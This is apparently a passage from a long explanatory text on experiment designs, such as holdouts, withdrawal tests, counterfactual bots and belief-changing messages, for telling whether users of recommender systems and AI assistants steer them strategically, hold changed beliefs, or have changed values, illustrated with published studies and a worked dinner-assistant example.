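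Suppose the company tells customers that their answers no longer affect the menu, and they believe it. If their acceptance rate falls from 73% to the holdout's 55%, steering is a good explanation for the whole effect. If it stays at 73%, current steering is a poor explanation for any of it. If it falls to 65%, steering accounts for a little under half of the effect in a simple logit calculation. The log-odds are 0.99 with the assistant, 0.62 after the announcement and 0.20 in the holdout, so the announcement removes 0.37 of the 0.79 difference.

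These inferences can go wrong in both directions. A taste for chili that depends on eating it often would also fade if the menu became milder, and a steering customer may keep accepting out of habit or because she doesn't believe the announcement. The timing of a change helps distinguish the two, since tastes rarely change overnight. Telling only some of the withdrawn customers about the change helps more. Both groups have lost the learning, so a difference between them points to what they believe about the system. Some experiments go further and change only what users are told.

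### Google's advertising experiments

Google's search advertising team developed a careful way to measure the lasting effects of past exposure to ads on users. The team wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which it called *ads blindness*, and whether good ads have the opposite effect, *ads sightedness*. The same design can be used for systems that infer one person's values, although the ads experiments did not study such systems.

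A plain A/B test can't measure user learning well. Suppose group A gets the usual ads and group B gets more of them. A difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of the extra ads with the effect of whatever group B has learned about ads over time. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the learned effect is often much smaller, so a slight seasonal change in the immediate effect can hide it. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for such changes with a statistical model.

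To solve this, they added a *post-period* after the treatment, in which both groups get identical ads. The immediate effects are then the same, so any remaining difference in clicks must come from the earlier exposure. They also ran an A/A test before the treatment, the *pre-period*, to check that the groups started out alike.

But the team gets no result until the treatment ends, which can take months. They therefore ran a second experiment alongside the first, giving treatment B to a different random set of cookies each day. Those cookies had almost always seen the usual ads until then. On any given day, the long-exposed group and the fresh group both see B and differ only in what they saw before. If the fresh group clicks on 3.0% of ads on day 60 and the long-exposed group clicks on 2.7%, then sixty days of B have made people about 10% less likely to click.

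Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click drifted toward a new level, and exponential curves with a single shared learning rate fitted the drift reasonably well. Their long-term studies usually ran a treatment for about three months. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove the effect, as measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Based on these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for long-term effects, and over two years cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half.

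The measurements could have reflected something unusual about people who keep their cookies for months. The team considered this unlikely because ad quality predicted the size of the effect, and it is hard to see why it would if the effect came from who keeps their cookies. They also found that larger changes in treatment produced larger effects.

The post-period measures a lasting change in users rather than a change in what they are shown. The link to ad quality suggests that people learned what to expect from an ad, which is a change in their beliefs. But a habit of not looking at that part of the page would produce the same clicks, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish the two.

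Google could give both groups the same ads by switching off the treatment. That isn't enough for a company that copies the design for a value learner, because two customers using the same assistant still get different dishes if it has learned different things about them. For a true post-period, the company has to give both groups the same fixed menu, or at least clear their profiles.

### Switching feeds off and on

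During the 2020 US election campaign, researchers ran what amounts to a withdrawal test on Facebook and Instagram by moving a sample of consenting users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

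The users had algorithmic feeds before the experiment began, so the algorithms may already have changed their politics. If that change lasted after the algorithm was removed, the experiment would have found no effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by switching some users onto the algorithmic feed and others off it.

They recruited active US users of X in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so some users of each feed had to switch and others did not. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ on each outcome.

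| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on affected political attitudes more than switching it off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made almost no difference to any political attitude, as on Facebook and Instagram.

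Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and users who had just switched to it began following such accounts. A chronological feed is built from followed accounts, so the algorithm could still affect what people saw after it was switched off. The researchers measured this by comparing the posts that participants saw, or would have seen, on the chronological feed. For people who had been switched to the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was nine percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. People whose algorithm was switched off kept following the accounts they already had.

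Switching off the algorithm was only a partial withdrawal, because the traces it left kept supplying similar content. Gauthier and colleagues add that studies in which people left a platform entirely did find some political effects. For example, deactivating Facebook reduced polarization in a 2018 experiment.

The experiment doesn't show whether people's attitudes would have lasted without the followed accounts, because no group had its new follows removed along with the algorithm. No one went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back either, so the evidence for persistence comes from people who had chosen the algorithmic feed before the study. They may differ from those who had chosen the chronological one. The asymmetry remained when the researchers weighted the two kinds of user to match on age, education and other measured traits, but they acknowledge that a trait such as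 a desire for control could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it.

The results are also uncertain because each of the two groups that began on the chronological feed had only about 600 people. By the rule of thumb above, an experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect differences of about seven points on an outcome that a quarter of people report. Most of the measured differences were around five points. Experiments that detect effects close to the limit of their power tend to overestimate them. However, the combined index of political views gave a clearer result (P = 0.004) than most of the separate questions.

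It is also unclear whether the survey picked up a change in values or in beliefs about the world. A person's view of a criminal investigation depends heavily on what she has read about it, and the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological one. Changed beliefs could therefore explain much of the result. Ranking crime above other issues sounds more like a value, but someone who has come to believe that crime is rising may rank it higher without caring about it any more than before.

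### Separating what the system supplies from what the user picks

Holdouts compare people, who react to the system. Another design replaces the person with software that behaves in a fixed way, so only the recommender can react. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) uses this design to estimate how much of the partisan video that people watch comes from the recommender.

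They started from the browsing records of 87,988 people in a representative US panel and selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 were almost entirely centrist, and the rest contained varying amounts of far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then kept watching what the real person had watched. Of the other three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

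The difference between what the first bot and a rule-following bot watch is what the real person's choices added. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. On average, real viewers watched more partisan content than they would have by blindly following the recommendations. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, and it widened by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video in the shared history. The differences were small for centrist viewers.

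In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching the videos in a centrist viewer's history. The sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's after about 30 videos. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed it further. Such figures can help in planning a withdrawal test or a post-period, because they measure how long a system takes to stop relying on a user's old history. They also suggest that a user can strategically change a system's recommendations by watching a few dozen videos.

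Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the bots "preference", but their design shows only a difference in behavior. The real person chose those videos while YouTube was recommending videos to her, and earlier recommendations may have shaped what she sought out. She may also have acted on mistaken beliefs or been trying to steer her feed. Their reading of viewing bursts has a similar problem. People who watched several far-right videos in a row went on to watch more of them than the recommender would have supplied. The researchers took this as a sign that preferences had changed, but a news event that held someone's attention for a week would produce the same viewing record.

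The study also has practical limits. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the data came only from desktop computers. The results apply to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm changes, and channel scores were missing for about 20% of videos. For an investigator with access to the system, the method is mainly useful as a supplement to a holdout. If recommendations change for bots with a frozen history, the change comes from the system or its supply of content, and it may be enough to explain some of the shift in users' behavior.

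### How the comparison can fail

*Treated users can affect the controls.* Hannah Li and colleagues studied this problem in online marketplaces such as Airbnb, according to Columbia Business School. Suppose there are 100 rooms, and better photos only draw guests from one listing to another. If visitors who see the better photos book 60 rooms, 40 are left for the control group. The photos appear to increase bookings by 50%, but showing them to everyone would still fill only 100 rooms. In the researchers' work, the bias from such effects reached 230%.

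Feeds have the same problem. A user on a chronological feed still reads posts by friends who write for the algorithm, so the control group gets a weakened version of the treatment. A sign of this is that the control group's behavior changes when the company changes the share of people who have the adaptive system. Li and colleagues suggest assigning whole clusters of users, such as regions, to the same group, or randomizing both buyers and sellers. The company can also switch the whole platform between versions from day to day. This suits effects that vanish overnight, but it's a poor way to study learned habits or tastes, which would carry over from the days when the system was on.

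The system's training data can also carry the influence. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that when a small group gets a new model, the existing model has already shaped that group's environment through its effects on popularity, creators and training data. This often biases the comparison toward whichever version serves the most people. That version is usually the control in a new product test, but in a 1% holdout it is the adaptive system, so a frozen or simpler alternative may look worse than it would if everyone used it.

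Controls may have adapted to earlier systems. In the feed experiments, people whose algorithm was switched off had already built up a list of follows under it. An investigator can check for this by comparing recent joiners with long-standing users. If the system has a clear effect on recent joiners but withdrawing it has none on long-standing users, past adaptation is a likely reason. Assigning people to groups at sign-up reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a newcomer to one feed has usually spent years on others.

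*One group may lose more people than the other.* In the X experiment, 22.7% of participants who had to switch feeds dropped out, against 20.9% of those who didn't. The researchers checked how much this could matter with *Lee bounds*, a method that calculates the best and worst cases. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 customers to each group, and 900 remain on the rotation while 800 remain with the assistant. Up to 100 of the 900 might have left if given the assistant. The analyst removes the 100 with the highest acceptance rates and recalculates the effect, then puts them back and removes the 100 with the lowest. For customers who would have stayed either way, the true effect should lie between the two results, apart from sampling error. The method assumes that the assistant never keeps someone who would otherwise have left. On X, the bounds didn't change the conclusions.

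*The trial may be too short.* The clearest sign is a difference between the groups that is still growing in the last week. The difference can also shrink, as people try a new feature out of curiosity and then drop it. A longer trial helps in both cases, but seasonal changes can then affect the results. *Novelty and Primacy* cautions that a treatment effect that varies with the season can look like user learning. For example, an assistant that recommends warming food would matter more in winter. The paper advises running the experiment longer or repeating it at another time of year.

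### Holdouts for chat assistants

Published long experiments on chat assistants are much harder to find than experiments on ads and feeds. One of the few is a 28-day chatbot study, which mainly provides evidence about what people say they want. The designs used for ads and feeds would also work for chat assistants, with some changes.

The natural control is the same model without memory. Companies update their models often, so both groups need to get each update on the same day, or investigators could mistake a change in the model for an effect of memory. The outcomes are also less clear-cut than whether someone accepts a dinner suggestion. An investigator could log how much background people include in their requests, how often they correct the assistant and which subjects they avoid.

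Suppose users stop mentioning that they are vegetarian because the assistant already has this in its memory. A value learner that counts mentions would lower its estimate of how much their diet matters to them. In a withdrawal test, the company would turn off memory for some of these users and tell them it had done so. If they start mentioning that they are vegetarian again within days, they had adapted to the assistant, and their diet matters to them as much as before.

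Like the effects of followed accounts, the effects of memory can last after it is turned off. Custom instructions a user wrote while memory was on will still shape the answers, and so will old conversations she copies into new ones. The company has to clear or record these. It should also ask participants which other assistants they use, because someone who loses memory in one product can move her personal questions to another, and her log will then look as though she has stopped caring about them.

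## Changing what users believe about the system

The most direct way to test whether users are acting strategically is to change only what they are told about the system, not how it behaves. Researchers randomly assign users to two groups and show both the same songs, dishes or videos. They tell one group that the system learns from their reactions and the other that it doesn't. If the groups then behave differently, neither the items nor the users' tastes can explain it, because both groups saw the same items and random assignment gives them a similar mix of tastes.

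### Two predictions that separate naive from strategic users

Cen and colleagues also write their definitions of naive and strategic users as formulas. With U(Z, B) again standing for the payoff from responding to item Z with behavior B, a naive user follows the policy

π_naive(Z) = arg max_B U(Z, B),

where "arg max" stands for the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible. A strategic user follows the policy

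π_strat(· ; A, T) = arg max_π E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)].

Here π is a rule for behaving, E is the expected value, T is the number of rounds, and A is the algorithm the user believes the system uses. A picks each new item based on the earlier items and responses.

A and T appear only in the strategic formula, which leads to two predictions.

Naive users behave the same way whatever they believe the system learns from. If one group of strategic users believes it learns from "likes" and another believes it learns from listening time, the two groups may behave differently.

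Strategic users have less reason to steer as the end approaches, while naive users behave the same however many rounds remain. Suppose the dinner customer steers to protect a varied menu worth 0.02 an evening to her, and everything else about a spicy dish adds up to 0.6. With 20 evenings left, steering adds 0.4 and she accepts 73% of spicy dishes. With five left, it adds 0.1 and she accepts 67%. With no evenings left to protect, she accepts 65%. A customer whose taste had changed would accept 73% throughout.

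An investigator can test both predictions without knowing anyone's tastes. But finding no difference doesn't prove that users are naive, since the prediction is only that some beliefs lead to different behavior. The investigator may have picked a message that nobody cared about, or strategic users may have had the same best response to both messages.

### The music player experiment

Cen and colleagues built a music player to test both predictions. They recruited 750 people from an online panel and excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behavior was more than four standard deviations from the average, which left 657. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs, or jump ahead within them.

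The player chose the songs at random from a bank of 196 popular songs in 16 genres, and nothing a participant did affected the choice. The researchers could therefore change what people believed about the algorithm without changing what they heard.

They varied two things, which made six combinations.

- **Incentive.** Half of the participants read that the study was testing an algorithm for discovering music, which would learn their preferences and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people in general like. This varies the time horizon, because only the first half had reason to expect that their behavior would affect later recommendations.
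- **Information.** All participants spent the first session, a warm-up, behaving as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, a third of them received the same instruction again. Another third read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and the rest read that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song.

The table gives the average effects, with standard errors in brackets. The two information columns compare participants who got information about the algorithm with those who got none, after adjusting for their behavior in the warm-up.

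| Outcome in the second session | Told that likes count | Told that listening time counts | Told to expect recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 (0.7) | −3.0 (0.7) | +3.6 (0.7) |
| Skips within five seconds | not significant | not significant | +3.0 (0.97) |
| Other clicks on the player | not significant | not significant | +6.9 (2.6) |
| Average listening time per song (log) | −0.04 (0.06) | +0.08 (0.06) | −0.2 (0.1) |
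| Variation in listening time (log) | −0.18 (0.07) | +0.16 (0.07) | −0.3 (0.1) |

Participants who expected recommendations gave more likes and dislikes and listened to each song for about a fifth less time. Cen and colleagues suggest that they gave up some enjoyment of the songs to give the algorithm more feedback. The result fits the model, since a listener with no later recommendations to improve would do better to stay with a song she likes.

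The information mainly affected likes and dislikes. It had no significant effect on skips, other clicks or average listening time. Cen and colleagues expected people who thought listening time counted to spend longer on songs they liked and less on others, which would make their listening times more varied. The estimated effect was in that direction but was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06).

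Even participants who got no information about the algorithm seem to have had beliefs about how it works. They used likes and dislikes more than participants who read that listening time counts, though neither group's instructions mentioned likes. They probably assumed, as many Spotify users would, that likes matter.

The paper gives two figures for the gap between the two informed groups. In the abstract, participants who thought likes counted used likes and dislikes 1.9 times as much as those who thought listening time counted, while in the text they used them 80% more. The group averages are 11.7 and 6.4, a ratio of 1.83. The regression without warm-up controls implies a ratio of about 1.88, which may be the source of the abstract's figure.

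#### The missing interaction

Information about the algorithm had about the same effect on everyone, and this one result fits the strategic formula badly. In that formula, A affects behavior only through later items, so the information should matter mainly to people who expect recommendations from the algorithm.

The regression measures effects on a log scale. The message that likes count raised likes and dislikes by 0.32, averaged over the two incentive groups. If it had affected only the people who expected recommendations, the effect would have been 0.64 for them and 0 for the others, a difference of 0.64. Cen and colleagues estimated a difference of −0.05, with a standard error of 0.17. For the message about listening time, they estimated a difference of 0.005, with a standard error of 0.18. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference, but these estimates rule out the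 strict version of the formula.

Cen and colleagues call the result surprising. They suggest that participants brought beliefs from other platforms and, when they had an incentive, used more likes whatever the instructions said. They also note that planning ahead on such platforms may be a habit that people follow even when it brings them nothing. Participants who expected no recommendations may also have wanted to help the study learn what people like, or to do what they thought the researchers wanted.

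### The case against demand effects

A *demand effect* is a change in behavior caused by participants guessing what the experimenter wants. Demand effects are a concern here because people who read that an algorithm uses likes may take that as a request for likes. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why demand effects can't explain their results.

The researchers argue that participants would have had trouble guessing what the study compared, because each saw only one description of it. The description also didn't say which actions mattered, yet participants who expected recommendations clicked more on parts of the player that the instructions never mentioned. This is good evidence that they weren't following a specific hint. But the two descriptions differ in more than the time horizon. People who know that an algorithm is studying their taste and that they will have to judge its suggestions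 may pay more attention and therefore click more on everything.

The researchers also point to changes in behavior that the information didn't mention. The best example is the fall in likes among people who read about listening time. Participants trying to cooperate might still have inferred this change, because being told to expect more attention to one signal suggests less attention to the others. The second example is weaker. In the discussion, the researchers write that people who read about likes "significantly" changed how much their listening times varied, but in the results they report p = 0.06 and call the evidence suggestive.

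Finally, reactions differed by age. Expecting recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, compared with 1.3 more for older participants. The older group added more likes and other clicks, but only the difference in skips was statistically significant. Cen and colleagues think a demand effect would have been similar for everyone, but people of different ages may have different ideas of how to be helpful.

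A result they don't use in this argument seems to support it better. Among frequent users of music services, expecting recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes (standard error 0.94), compared with 1.5 (1.13) among infrequent users. People who stand to gain more from good recommendations would steer more, but they have no obvious reason to be more eager to please. However, frequent users may just be more comfortable with the buttons, and the comparison is imprecise because there were only 200 infrequent users.

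Demand effects probably don't explain all of the results. The incentive effects are better evidence of planning ahead than the information effects, which were just as large in people with nothing to gain. An experiment could measure demand effects directly by telling one group what result the researchers hope for and seeing how much its behavior changes.

### What participants reported

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, 47% of participants clearly described strategic behavior on their own platforms, 28% described none and 25% gave unclear answers.

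The 47% is a rough figure. Its standard deviation across the ten sessions was 19 percentage points, so a single session could easily have given 30% or 65%. The question also gave examples of strategic behavior, which may have prompted some people to agree, and the participants were not a representative sample. An earlier draft by Cen and colleagues gave 60%, but that was the share of people expecting recommendations who said they strategized during the experiment.

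The answers are useful for interpreting logs. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song he hated because he wanted more punk. Others said they leave a playlist running for a day or two to change their recommendations, keep several YouTube accounts so that opening a friend's link doesn't affect their main one, or use a private window when they only want to check something. Some try to be unpredictable so that the algorithm won't pigeonhole them.

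People's reports of whether they had changed how they interacted were a poor guide to what they did. The message that likes count raised likes and dislikes by 3.7 among people who said they had changed and by 2.1 among those who said they hadn't. The message about listening time lowered them by 2.7 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. Neither difference between the groups was significant, so an investigator can't use a survey to identify the people who steer the system and treat the rest as naive.

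A survey is more useful for finding out what users believe, so that the investigator can choose a message that contradicts those beliefs. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reviews studies of users' "folk theories" about how algorithms work. In one study, TikTok users followed accounts and shared videos to make their own feeds fit their identities and to resist the suppression of marginalized groups in other people's feeds.

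### People who believe they are training an AI

*How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, the research team's summary for the panel company CloudResearch, describes the music study as a preprint. Apparently, no journal has published the study since, and nobody has repeated it on another music player. The closest independent evidence comes from experiments that change whether people think an AI is learning from them.

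Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training.

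The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less (p = 0.01), but treated fair offers as the others did. Rejecting $3 cost at most 15 cents, because participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. In a second experiment, participants also rejected more unfair offers when only other people would meet the AI.

The training group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI", which may have acted as a demand cue by making them feel watched. According to Government Technology, the researchers later removed the webcam and people still gave up money to make the AI fairer.

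These results support the music study's main claim that behavior depends on what people think the system will learn, but they support the strategic formula less well. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting low offers would have earned them the most, both by giving them money immediately and by teaching the AI to accept low offers from them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than on calculating future reward.

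Changing what people believe about the system therefore detects both self-interested steering and choices people make to set an example, such as rejecting a low offer so that an AI will learn to be fair. These choices are poor evidence of what a person would accept for herself, but they may reflect how she wants the system to treat people. A value learner that subtracts them would lose that information.

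### A trial for the dinner assistant

The meal service can use the same design. In the original version of the example, customers accepted 50% of spicy dishes before the assistant arrived, and they now accept 73.1%, though nothing outside the service has changed. Some may be steering, some may wrongly believe that spicy food is healthier, and some may have come to like it.

For two weeks, the company offers three randomly chosen groups the same fixed list of dishes, whatever they answer. It tells the first group that their answers will shape their menus from the third week on. It gives the second group *unrecorded sessions* and tells them that the assistant doesn't learn from their answers in these sessions. The third group is told the same, and also that the spicy dishes are no healthier than the mild ones. The messages have to be true, and the company needs to count the answers for the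 trial, so it should promise only that the assistant will never use them.

| Group | Accepts spicy dishes | Log-odds | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers recorded | 73.1% | 1.0 | |
| Answers not recorded | 64.6% | 0.6 | 0.4 (strategy) |
| Not recorded, health belief corrected | 57.4% | 0.3 | 0.3 (belief about the world) |
| Before the assistant | 50.0% | 0 | 0.3 (values) |

The whole shift is 1.0 in log-odds. The promise removes 0.4 and the correction removes 0.3, which leaves 0.3 for changed values. The trial doesn't measure this last part directly, since it is whatever remains once the company has removed the other causes it thought of.

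#### How many choices the trial needs

A more exact form of the earlier rule of thumb, for the same 80% chance of detection and a two-sided test at the 5% level, is that each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent choices, where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The contrast between recorded and unrecorded answers gives 7.84 × 0.425 / 0.085², or about 460 choices per group. The health correction has a smaller effect and needs a little over 700.

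Choices by the same customer aren't independent. If each customer makes a choice on ten evenings and the correlation between her choices is 0.3, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many choices. That is about 1,700 choices per group, from 170 customers.

These numbers are enough to show that some customers are steering, but not to estimate the amount precisely. With 460 independent choices per group, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 0.4 runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. Narrowing it to within 0.1 on either side would take about 3,600 choices per group.

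Simulated customers may be a poor substitute for real ones in this trial. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested language models that each imitated a real person, using that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the models' answers to new questions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own. Among other distortions, the models were too rational, which is a serious flaw when the question is whether real people plan ahead.

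#### What the split assumes

Adding up the parts assumes that each has the same size whether or not the others are present, which may be false. Suppose some customers accept spicy dishes to keep them on the menu, and want them there because they think spicy food is healthy. Correcting that belief would remove their reason to steer, so the correction would have a larger effect on customers whose answers count. A fourth group, with recorded answers and a corrected health belief, can check this. If the parts add up, the group's log-odds will be 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and its acceptance rate will be 66.8%. A clearly lower rate would mean that strategy and belief overlap, and the company should then report the overlap separately instead of assigning it to either.

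The split also assumes that the noise stays constant. A customer who hears that her answers don't count may answer carelessly. If the noise grew by two-thirds, her log-odds of accepting would fall from 1.0 to 0.6, and she would accept 64.6% of the time, as in the table, even if she had never steered. The company can check for this with a dish that customers usually decline and where they have no reason to steer. If they used to accept it 26.9% of the time, the same increase in noise would raise the rate to 35.4%, while an end to steering would not change it. The ultimatum game experiments are a reason to run this check, since people who know that an AI is learning from them may change how they decide, not only their reasons.

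The messages can also create demand effects. Customers may read the health correction as a hint that the company wants them to order less spicy food. To account for this, the company can send the second group a correction of the same length about something unrelated to spice, such as a wrong delivery time. It can also check whether the messages change behavior they don't mention, such as dessert orders.

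Like the holdout comparison, even a clean split describes only the group, not individual customers. Cen and colleagues note the same limit in their study, which shows average effects but not how many people strategized.

### How the trial can mislead

In this example, any adapted behavior that the messages fail to remove is counted in the last row of the table, and the company would mistake it for a change in taste. If customers had instead been holding back to avoid too many curries, the remaining adapted behavior would hide part of a real change in taste.

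*Customers may not notice or believe the promise.* If only half of them believe that their answers are unrecorded, the group accepts 68.9% instead of 64.6%. The estimate for strategy then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the estimate for values rises by 0.2. The trial would also need about 1,800 choices per group to detect the smaller difference.

Many people don't read such notices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, let participants choose whether to train an AI and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed to the training and skipped the information. They then played like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Longer notices led to similar reading times and behavior. Because participants chose whether to read, the readers may have differed from the others to begin with. The meal service should still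 put its promise on the screen where customers accept or decline a dish.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested how 610 people responded to the threat of a data leak. A vague risk made them less willing to use AI personalization, but a stated risk of 30% did not. A vague privacy promise could likewise change customers' behavior by making them think about leaks for the first time. The promise should state which answers it covers, who will see them and when it ends.

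The company should also ask customers afterwards what they believed. It shouldn't drop those who doubted the promise, because they may be the ones who steer most. The company can instead divide the difference between the groups by the share who believed the promise. In the example, dividing 4.25 percentage points by one half recovers the full 8.5. This gives the effect on people who believed the promise, and it works only if the promise had no effect on those who didn't.

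People who change their behavior to train an AI may keep the new behavior out of habit. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies with the ultimatum game. Participants who had trained an AI in a session of about five minutes came back two or three days later, learned that they were no longer training one, and went on playing as they had before. Kool described this as habit formation, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. But the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, and some may have come to care more about fairness, which would be a change in values.

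If habit preserves half of the steering in the dinner trial, the unrecorded group accepts 69.0%. That is almost the same rate as when half of the customers doubt the promise, so the company can't tell from the first two weeks alone which problem it has. A longer trial helps, since a habit should weaken as customers find that nothing depends on their answers. Comparing them with new customers, who haven't had time to form the habit, also helps. But if five minutes of play can produce a habit that lasts for days, the comparison has to use only the new customers' first few sessions.

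*Some beliefs are true.* The correction worked because the health belief was false. If the spicy dishes really did contain more vegetables, and customers had learned this from the assistant's descriptions, the company would have no honest message that could remove the belief, so its effect would stay in the last row. Beliefs about the system are easier to handle because the company can stop recording and then truthfully say so.

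It can, however, change the dishes. If a mild version has the same vegetables and customers know this, they no longer have a health reason to prefer the spicy one, so any remaining preference has another cause. Without such a substitute, the company can't use this test to separate the true belief from taste. Mistaking the belief for taste may do no harm while the belief stays true, because customers who want spicy food for the vegetables will still be glad to get it. Once the kitchen changes the recipe, though, those customers will want something else and the assistant will keep sending them curry.

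## Asking what a person would choose without the system

A *counterfactual question* asks customers what they would have chosen under other conditions. Asking it takes a few minutes, while the dinner trial takes two weeks, hundreds of customers and a promise that the company has to keep. An analyst can also estimate the answer with a model fitted to the customers' logs, even for a system that the company hasn't launched yet.

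### Wording the question

When a customer has just accepted a spicy dish, the company can ask her to imagine the same evening with one thing changed. The wording of the question determines which explanation her answer tests.

| Question | What it asks her to set aside | What a "no" points to |
|---|---|---|
| Would you have accepted if the assistant couldn't learn from your answer? | The effect on later suggestions | A strategic response |
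| Would you have accepted if you knew the dish was no healthier than the mild one? | One belief about the food | A changed belief about the world, if she acquired it recently |
| Would you have accepted if you had never used the assistant and the dish had come from the old rotation? | Everything the assistant has changed | An effect of the assistant, whatever its cause |

Asking what she would choose if she had never used the assistant can show an effect but not its cause, as with a holdout. No wording isolates a change in values, because "if you still had your old tastes" assumes that she already knows whether they changed, so the company has to infer the change from her other answers. If she would still accept when her answer wasn't recorded and her health belief was corrected, but wouldn't have accepted before the assistant, the most likely explanation is a new taste or a habit.

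Small differences in wording matter. "If nobody were watching" removes embarrassment as well as steering, so a "no" would be ambiguous.

"Has the assistant made you like spicy food more?" is a poor question because a customer who has always loved chili may say "yes, much more." In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) call this *response substitution*, meaning that people answer a question about change by stating their current opinion. They studied such questions in political polls. In 2017, a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway.

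In their alternative, the customer gives two ratings instead of estimating a change. She first rates how much she likes spicy food, and then says how she would have rated it if she had never used the assistant. The difference between the ratings is her estimate of the assistant's effect.

Graham and Coppock checked both formats against randomized experiments in which only some participants saw a piece of information. They tested ten pieces of information on Democrats and Republicans separately, which gave 20 comparisons. The change question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of them, and the two-level question did so in 3. A later note, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*, corrects some details but leaves these counts unchanged.

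People's guesses still differed significantly from the experimental result in 6 of the 20 comparisons. In one experiment, some participants read that a little-known Republican legislator had been accused of sexual harassment. Reading this lowered Republicans' support for him by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, but their guesses implied a fall of only 1.1. It made almost no difference to Democrats' support, though their guesses implied a fall of half a point. Graham and Coppock therefore treat these guesses as a measure of what people believe about the effect.

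A company with a holdout can check its customers' guesses in the same way. In the autumn example, customers with the assistant accepted 73% of spicy dishes and customers on the rotation accepted 55%. If customers with the assistant guess that they would have accepted 66% without it, they have noticed only 7 points of the 18-point difference.

### Why people misjudge their earlier tastes

The participants in these experiments had read the information a few minutes earlier, whereas people asked about life before the assistant must look back over months. Graham and Coppock cite long-term studies in which people remembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they had been. A customer who has come to love chili may therefore believe that she always liked it, and her answer would hide part of a real change in values.

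People can also make the opposite error. Other studies found that people exaggerate favorable changes in their personality, so a customer who is proud of her adventurous eating may overstate how timid she used to be. A company can't correct for both errors with one adjustment, but it can avoid relying on memory by asking people what they like before launch and again later. The question about unrecorded answers is less prone to these memory errors, since the customer only has to imagine tonight's choice under a different rule.

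### Hypothetical bias

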